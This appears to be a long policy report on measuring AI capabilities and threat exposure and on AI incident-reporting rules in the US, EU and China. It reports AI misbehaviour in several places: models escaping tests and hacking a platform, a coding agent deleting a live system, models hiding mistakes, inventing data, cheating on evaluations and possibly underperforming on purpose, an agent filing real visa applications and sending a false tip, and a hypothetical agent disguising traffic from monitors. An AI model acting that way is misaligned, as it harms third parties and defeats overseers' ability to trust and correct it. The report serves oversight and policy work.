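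The remedy is harder tasks, which METR added in November, but at the present pace a task set that reaches four times the current horizon would last only about seven months. Long tasks are also expensive to time, and in January METR had human times for five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. New tasks can change the measured horizons of old models. One GPT-4 version's measured horizon fell 57% in January even though the model had not changed. Testers can correct for this by running old models on the new tasks, as METR did for 14 of its 33 models, but developers had already withdrawn some of the others.

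Leaked questions can also inflate scores, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers may reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. To prevent this, Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test questions, monthly replacements, and tests that a computer generates on the spot. When METR left out its public tasks, most models' time horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at the optimisation problems that make up a few of them. This seems plausible, but with so few tasks it is hard to tell a leak from a real strength.

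A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, or behave better than it would in normal use. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately, but found many cases of cheating, which can inflate a score. Reviewing the reasoning works only if the developer shares it and it reflects how the model reached its answer. METR expected to have to do considerable further work as models improve.

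Conversely, models can mistake the real world for a test. Narayan told Parliament that in some of the summer's incidents, agents that testers had placed in a supposed simulation continued to treat their environment as simulated after they reached the real internet. AISI, which had an incident of its own, is now restricting internet access during its tests and monitoring them in real time. This should make testing safer, though the restrictions could also make it less like real use.

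An unchanged model can become more capable after release if it gets better tools or more computing time, and a score from the release date doesn't include those gains. METR compared the same models in two software frameworks and found modest differences. GPT-4o's horizon, for example, was nine minutes in one and six in the other. But both frameworks were general-purpose, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a skilled criminal could achieve with tools built for hacking.

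Testers can track changes in capability by recording the tools and computing time used for each score, and testing again when either changes. This works reasonably well for a company's own product, though METR needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation. It works badly for open-weight models because testers can't try every combination of tools that people might build around them, so the scores are best read as minimum estimates of what those models can do.

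The hardest models to assess are those that outsiders never test. Even public models can go unmeasured. In May, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Outsiders need the company's permission to test internal models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. This is much better than no access, but officials who read the public version have to trust METR on much of the assessment.

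### A new point or a new trend?

A record result doesn't necessarily mean progress has sped up. If the best horizon is eight hours in January and doubles every 3.6 months, it should reach about 17 hours by May. A model that reaches 16 hours in May would set a record and still be slightly behind the trend. Officials would update the capability entry but have no reason to change their forecast.

A single surprising result is also weak evidence that progress has sped up. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was about five hours, held by Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, measured 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But if the horizon had kept to its old trend of doubling every seven months, it would have been about 6.4 hours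 when Opus 4.6 was released. That is within Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone could not rule out the old pace. METR's November reading of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, although it comes from a harder set of tasks.

A better approach uses many results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves with steady and rising rates of progress to past data, then checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This test reduces the risk of mistaking random noise for a change in the rate of progress, but it needs enough results from after the change, so it can usually confirm one only some time after it happens.

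In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. For example, nobody knows whether going from a one-hour time horizon to two hours is as big an improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found evidence of this problem in METR's data. Tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model could therefore appear to leap ahead just because it had reached an easy stretch of the scale. This is less likely when several measures agree, which is a good reason to follow more than one.

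The trend officials see may also depend on which models they include. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same pace before and after, could explain the data from public models alone. In his view, the results for Anthropic's internal models rule that explanation out.

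## How can exposure to AI threats be measured?

A hospital's exposure to AI threats depends not only on AI capabilities but also on who wants to attack it, how good its defences are and how much damage a successful attack would do. When capabilities rise, exposure can therefore rise faster, more slowly or not at all.

Security analysts often break risk into three factors with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies it to AI. Threat covers the actors who could cause harm and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. The factors can change separately. Polio vaccination, for example, made people much less vulnerable, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists.

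Suppose criminals attack a hospital's network 20 times a month, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success stops the booking system for two days. The hospital loses an average of two days a month. Then the criminals get access to Heron 4, the hypothetical new hacking model, and double their attacks to 40. If nothing else changes, the hospital loses four days a month. If the hospital repairs its software faster and only 2% of attacks succeed, it loses 1.6 days, less than before the criminals had Heron 4. If Heron 4 also makes each attack more effective and 10% succeed, the hospital loses eight days. A test of Heron 4's abilities would give the same result in all three cases.

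The Federation of American Scientists treats the formula as a rule of thumb because the factors affect one another. Attackers who fail at a well-defended hospital, for example, may target a neighbouring one instead. With AI agents, threat and vulnerability can merge, since a powerful system under weak oversight may itself become the threat.

Officials also lack good numbers for much of the formula. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point out that we may know AI helps with some cyber tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. They describe a proposal that governments put less effort into predicting probabilities and more into reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm spreads. A common operating picture should probably start with vulnerability too,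 because a hospital can count its own servers with unfixed security flaws even though nobody can count the criminals who might attack them.

The table gives examples of indicators for four kinds of threat.

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Misuse reports from developers | Unpatched flaws and time to repair | Days of lost service |
| Biological misuse | Intelligence on intent | Gaps in checks on orders for materials | People infected |
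| Fraud and influence | Accounts that developers close | Payments that nobody double-checks | Money lost, opinions changed |
| Agents exceeding instructions | Near misses in testing and use | Permissions wider than the task needs | Time and cost of undoing the damage |

### Cyberattacks and repair times

Developers can sometimes tell when customers use their models for crime, and they publish some of the cases. For example, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports Google's allegation that a group called Outsider Enterprise used its Gemini model to build websites for text-message scams. Such reports are good evidence that misuse happens but weak evidence of how common it is. If a developer closes 200 accounts in spring and 400 in autumn, it may have more criminal customers or just better detection. Developers also can't monitor private copies of open-weight models.

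The number of unpatched flaws is a more direct measure, but how long each flaw stays open after attackers can exploit it matters more. Suppose a hospital has 30 servers with the same flaw and repairs ten at the end of each week. If attackers need two weeks to develop a working attack, the last ten servers are exposed for one week, or 70 server-days in total. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the total rises to 360 server-days, about five times as much. A hospital that repairs every server within a day has no exposure in either case. Officials would therefore want to know both how fast organisations repair each important flaw and how fast attackers can exploit it.

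The consequences of an attack depend on which other systems it can reach. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread automatically between connected systems and did damage far beyond its original target. An exposure estimate for a single hospital could leave out damage that spreads through a network the hospital shares with its suppliers.

### The dispute over biological weapons

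Intelligence agencies can supply evidence about intent, which no model test can measure. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October that it had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. He worries most about AI's potential effect on biological weapons, but that misuse has not happened yet. Officials therefore have no past cases to count, and they disagree about how much weight to put on test scores.

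The scores could matter because an attacker may lack expert advice, among other things, and a model that answers hard laboratory questions could supply some of it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an AI system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier.

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes from the *Guardian*, responds that besides information, an attacker still needs practical know-how, materials, equipment and a means of delivery. She is more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there".

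A hypothetical example shows why she may be right about who gains most. Suppose an attacker must get past three barriers: information, materials and laboratory skill. A beginner has a 10% chance at each, or 0.1% overall. If AI removes the information barrier, the beginner's chance rises to 1%. A well-funded team has a 50% chance at information and 90% at each of the others, so the same AI raises its overall chance from about 40% to 81%. The beginner's chance grows tenfold, but that is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 40 for the team.

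There are many more beginners than well-funded teams, so even a small increase in each beginner's ability could matter. AI might also lower the skill barrier by helping beginners work out why an experiment failed. Experiments in which people do harmless laboratory work with and without a model would give better evidence of this than written tests, which can't settle the question. Access to materials needs a separate indicator, such as suppliers' reports of suspicious orders.

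### Fraud and influence

Police and banks can measure fraud by victims and money lost, but the figures are often late. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, includes a Taiwanese romance scam that used voice cloning. Prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026 and estimated that more than 20,000 victims had lost at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). The group had begun creating fake dating profiles in 2022, so an official who relied on indictments would have learned of the scam about four years after it started.

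It is also hard to say how much of the loss is due to AI, since romance scams existed long before voice cloning. Comparing the average loss in similar scams with and without cloned voices would give one estimate. Banks could also report payments their staff stopped in time, which would give earlier notice than completed frauds do.

The number of fake political videos is a poor measure of their influence, because one video that changes how people vote does more harm than a hundred that nobody believes. Officials would need audience figures and opinion surveys, and even these might not separate a video's effect from that of everything else in a campaign.

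### Agents and near misses

An AI agent can do serious damage without a hostile person involved. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe how, in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, received a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. The important vulnerability was the agent's permission to delete a live system. Someone could have found it beforehand by comparing the agent's permissions with its task.

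Near misses are especially useful for measuring exposure because they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Developers have records of many of them. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models during training or evaluation, including attempts to hide mistakes and invent data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also promised to disclose such cases more systematically, so a higher number of reports next year may only reflect more disclosure, not more incidents.

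People who collect near misses disagree on what counts as one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes any event that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database is stricter. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), counts a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually excludes one that detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked as designed.

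That rule makes sense for a record of harm, but it would leave a gap in a common operating picture. Suppose a filter blocks 50 attempts by a hospital's AI agent to delete patient records in one month. None of these attempts would enter the database, yet the hospital's managers should know that only that filter protects the records.

### Two public collections of incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which finds AI incidents and hazards in news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.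 The models also label each article, and the event's label changes if most of its articles' labels differ from it.

An incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 by the start of December, an increase of roughly 24 a day. Its methodology page gives two different averages, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD is also relabelling cases from before November 2024, so some of the added cases may not be new.

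Many of the hazards are only warnings. Over three days in September, the OECD list gained hazards based on public statements by China's minister of state security, the UN human rights chief and Anthropic's chief executive. A week with many speeches about AI can therefore raise the total even if AI does no extra damage. Officials who use the monitor should at least count incidents and hazards separately.

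The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. Atherton and McGregor tell them to include a case if they can identify a specific event that caused or nearly caused harm, and if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI. Articles about the same event share one incident number. By mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828, less than a tenth of the OECD's total. The difference is probably because the OECD uses automated sorting and includes warnings, so it is weak evidence of which collection is more complete.

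Editors' choices also affect which incidents enter the database. Atherton added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up 36% from 109 in the previous three months, but many of them were old. Of the 25 new entries on political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

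### Why counts are not rates

An incident enters a collection only if somebody detects it and somebody reports it:

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance that a detected incident is reported

Recorded AI incidents can rise while actual incidents fall if detection and reporting improve. Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents in a country's hospitals in one year. Staff detect 40% of them and report 25% of those, so the national database records 10. The next year, the hospitals train their staff and the government opens a reporting line. Only 80 incidents occur, but staff detect 60% and report half of those, so the database records 24. New laws that require companies to report incidents could produce the same effect.

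Long-term trends in AI incident reports are hard to interpret. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, found that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. An increase in harm probably explains part of the rise, since many more people used AI. But journalists also became more interested in AI, and that alone would raise the count.

Detection and reporting are uneven as well as incomplete. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, found that incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent cases from wealthy countries, famous companies and the English-language press, and to underrepresent those from inside private organisations or from ordinary administration. For example, Heron 2, the old model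 that sorts referral letters, could delay hundreds of patients without any press coverage.

Officials could correct a count of incidents if they knew how likely incidents were to be detected and reported. To estimate this, they could pick 50 hospitals at random, search their records thoroughly and check how many of the incidents they found had reached the database. They could also compare two lists. If one list has 40 incidents, the other has 50 and 20 appear on both, the second list includes half of the first. If it also includes half of all incidents, the true total is about 100. This works only if the lists are independent. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database both depend heavily on the news, so they tend to include and miss the same cases, and the estimate would be too low.

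To calculate a rate, incidents need to be compared with how much AI is used, such as the number of referral letters sorted or miles driven, rather than with the amount of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk by OECD staff, reported that incidents had stayed stable relative to all AI events in the news, and the OECD monitor later reported a fall in their share of AI news. But a wave of product launches would lower that share without making anyone safer.

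Better classification has a similar limit, because it can't add incidents that nobody reported. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports into standard categories, and a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Consistent categories make the reports easier to search.

### What outsiders can see

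Bollinger and colleagues studied how researchers outside governments and AI companies could use open-source intelligence, meaning analysis of publicly available information, to detect AI systems operating outside human control before anyone reports an incident. They reviewed research, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety, and identified 12 kinds of observable trace. They rated each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would help detection. The table shows six of them.

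| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, in which an AI system manipulates them or disobeys | High | High |
| An agent doing far more than its task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the cloud companies that run models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copies across computer systems | Low, but high with regulators' access | High |
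| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Reports in incident databases | High | Medium |

Only the first two of the 12 received a high rating for both. The ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often each trace would reveal a real case. Bollinger and colleagues, writing in June 2026, say they could not validate their methods because no loss of control had been confirmed. Published conversations have the same weakness as news reports, since people mostly share the strange ones.

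The study is optimistic about how much outsiders can do without help from AI companies. It calls network traffic to cloud providers the most reliable detection point and says that monitoring it needs no privileged access. But it also says that the cloud providers are the ones who can see such traces, and it recommends formal agreements to share the data. An independent group could probably start collecting published conversations now, but it would need those agreements to make much use of the traffic.

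Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source methods can reveal anomalies and help justify access to private data. But on their own, these methods would be too slow to catch a loss of control as it happened, and their findings would be uncertain. Companies hold much of the best evidence, such as a model's internal logs. Outsiders can see even less when an agent runs on its owner's hardware instead of a cloud service.

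## What must AI companies tell governments, and how soon?

AI developers have much of the evidence that outsiders lack, and several governments now require them to share some of it. The main tool is the incident report, which a company must file when something goes badly wrong with one of its models.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives its full text. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It doesn't cover very capable models trained with less, though it encourages their developers to report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use nearly the same definitions. The EU combines its AI Act with a voluntary code of practice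 for general-purpose models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares that code with Chinese rules.

| | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it | May they pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, to the legislature, governor, state agencies and federal government |
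| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, to other government bodies |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yes, to the same kinds of body as in California |
| EU, AI Act and code (in force) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for cybersecurity breaches | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, under confidentiality rules |
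| China (in force) | Companies that operate networks | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 4 hours for most companies | Cyberspace regulator | Yes, up to the national regulator |

### Three American clocks

If a developer learns of a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, it must tell New York and Illinois by Thursday morning but has until 16 March to tell California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

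The states also count their reporting deadlines from different events. California counts from when the company discovers the incident. Illinois counts from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, so a long internal investigation doesn't postpone the deadline. New York uses the same test as Illinois but also mentions the company's own determination that an incident has occurred, which may cause disputes about which date applies. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new state office can make rules, so it could settle which date applies.

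The offices that receive these reports may forward them, but none of the three laws requires them to. California could therefore receive a report about a model that federal agencies use and not pass it on to the federal government. New York's wording is the broadest and appears to allow its office to tell other states. All three states exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

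If a state accepts an equivalent federal reporting rule, companies may eventually be able to follow that rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of every report. The California and Illinois laws have no such requirement, so officials there might have to rely on the federal government to tell them about incidents.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, even if no incident has occurred. These summaries may be more useful for a common operating picture than the incident reports, since outsiders know little about internal deployment. But each company does its own assessment, and the laws don't require it to list its internal models or say how many staff use them.

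### What applies now in Europe and China

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that a company that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less nervous about reporting early. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, but it doesn't apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027.

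China controls public AI services mainly before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers whose models could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment. Official guidelines from September 2025 sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The four-hour deadline comes from the Cyberspace Administration's general measures on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and were not written with AI in mind. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

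### When an agent escapes from a test

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI made this public, although no disclosure rule required it to, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

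In a hypothetical case, an agent running on a model called Heron 4 leaves its developer's test environment, breaks into a hosting company and reads customer records. The clean-up costs $20 million and nobody is hurt. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control and theft of or tampering with a model's weights, count only if they lead to death or injury. A third, harm from a "catastrophic risk", counts only if the risk was of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The clean-up cost in this case is 2% of that $1 billion.

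The remaining kind, which requires no damage, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Heron 4 would not meet this definition if it simply found a badly configured network connection, because that involves no deception. The developer might have to report if the model disguised its traffic so that the developer's monitors missed it. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so the answer there would probably be the same.

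OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The law's definition of an incident already does not require the model to be on the market, and the report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's proposed new definition would therefore change more than the extension would. According to Constantin, it would apply to behaviour that could get round another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would clearly include Heron 4's break-in, but might not include an agent that deleted a hospital's bookings without exposing anything confidential.

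California can still take a developer to court when no report was due. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, saying a lack of safeguards led to the hack. A lawsuit may make developers more careful, but this one came almost four months after the hack, too late to warn other companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

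Under European rules, Heron 4's break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company that signed the code must report within five days. The developer could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but if Heron 4 was still in testing and no customer had access to it, a plain reading of the exemption would cover the whole episode.

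The exemption seems likely to protect a developer whose model had never been on the market, but it would be much harder to invoke if the developer was testing a model that it already sold. The agent's break-in at a real company is a weak objection to this reading, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is hardly that. A stronger objection is that the Act already reaches some models before release. Under Article 52, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. However, this is a duty to announce the model, not to report its accidents.

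China's registration rules cover services for the public, so they would not apply to an unreleased agent. The hosting company might still have to report the intrusion under the general cybersecurity measures. Officials could then learn about the attack from the victim within hours, without knowing that an AI agent had carried it out.

### Early access to models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns a model's capabilities before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting White House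 and cybersecurity officials.

Developers can voluntarily ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get the model. For example, if a developer planned to give Heron 4 to selected banks on 1 March, federal agencies could start testing it on 30 January. The public release might be months later.

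Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, expect customers and policymakers to press developers to take part. They also note that developers will find it hard to predict which models qualify, because the benchmarking is classified. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but only by telling the government about the model.

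The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but this limits only the powers the order itself creates. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5.

The only channel the order creates for reporting problems is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, so a developer could give the NSA early access to every model without mentioning a break-in. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary too. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release.

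### Employees who speak up

If a company keeps an incident quiet, its staff may be the only people who can tell the government. SB 53 forbids developers to punish, or silence by contract, certain employees who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

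These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a break-in while fixing something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee must also reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger to the public. The July hack fell below the reporting threshold, so keeping it secret would probably not have broken SB 53's reporting rule, and a worried employee would have had to argue that the danger was catastrophic.

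Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

### Near misses and a 24-hour rule

Most of the American definitions exclude near misses, because they require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophe happened. But in October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the British government would examine how to identify and report both serious AI incidents and near misses. The government may use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. No reporting duty exists yet, and the government still has to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators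 who would need to deliver them". This wording suggests that some of the duty could fall on the organisations that run essential services, which would often know less than the developer about what the model did.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal for near misses. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. It would make specific claims, each supported by evidence from tests. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

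For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. If the company then found that the model had helped a user attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed. Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on a night shift can compare an event with a list of claims, even though they may have no expert to judge what is plausible.

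Other dangerous industries already have similar rules. American nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2024 one plant notified the regulator because a backup structure for containing radiation had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. An escaped AI agent is clearly comparable to a genetically engineered organism that escapes containment, which laboratories must report to the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours, even if nobody falls ill.

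As written, however, the proposal would not have covered the July hack, because it requires a national security case only before public release. Ortega notes that developers could also write one for internal models. If that case included a claim such as "Heron 4 cannot leave our test environment", any escape would be reportable within a day, whatever the damage.

A more serious difficulty is deciding how much an event must weaken a claim before the developer has to report it. Suppose a developer claims that Heron 4 refuses 99% of requests for help with hacking, because it refused 9,900 out of 10,000 in tests. One more failure after release lowers the rate to 98.99%. This weakens the claim slightly, but an agency that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to future research. Governments could require a report whenever an event would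 have changed the decision to release the model.

Developers would also have an incentive to make few or vague claims, so that fewer events contradicted them. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but would also give the agency more influence over releases than Executive Order 14409 allows.

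### Should reporting be voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point to July 2026, when the company disclosed the hack even though the law did not require it to. Legislators have to define incidents in advance, and AI changes so quickly that they will often choose the wrong definition. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. A legal duty may also encourage a company to let its lawyers decide what it must report. Without that duty, its engineers might have shared more, and sooner, with officials they trusted.

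This argument has some force for minor problems and near misses, where a government wants companies to report candidly and often. It is much weaker for serious incidents. Outsiders know about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it, and they can't tell how many others companies have kept quiet. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes only days after OpenAI did. They may have looked for such cases because of OpenAI's news, or they may have already known and said nothing. A reporting duty with a deadline would have made it easier to tell which.

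Voluntary promises can also lapse. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to a watchdog called the Midas Project, OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control. OpenAI now supports a stronger duty, at least for one kind of incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the company's request for it in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Constantin notes that the company once opposed SB 53.

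Legal duties don't guarantee honest reports. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for failing to report an incident, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to face the fine. New York can fine repeat violators up to $3 million. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of whether developers follow their published safety frameworks, including their procedures for identifying incidents. But the audits don't have to cover the law's section on incident reports, so an auditor could approve a company's procedures without checking whether it had reported every incident.

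## How do separate reports become one picture, and who compiles it?

Even an honest incident report contains only what the company that filed it knows. Somebody has to combine it with reports from affected organisations, testers, intelligence agencies and the press to build a common operating picture.

Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 show how evidence of AI incidents can be scattered across agencies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one application dated from May and 19 from August, and that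 an Anthropic model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. Until Anthropic disclosed these incidents, the State Department and the police probably had no reason to connect the applications with the tip.

### From a report to an entry

Suppose a national fusion team covers Heron 2, a model that sorts referral letters for forty hospitals. On Monday, 1 March, a nurse reports that several routine letters have appeared at the top of her hospital's queue. She suspects someone is hiding instructions in letters so that the model moves patients up.

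The team saves her report exactly as she wrote it, because a summary might leave out something that matters later, such as the version of the booking software. The team also gives the report a number and notes when it arrived.

Next, the team checks how she knows. She saw the queue herself, so she is a good source on the order of the letters, but she is a weaker source on the cause because she hasn't looked for hidden text. Intelligence services often grade the source and the information separately. In the Admiralty code, which NATO countries use, a letter from A to F rates the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information's credibility, with F and 6 used when these can't be judged.

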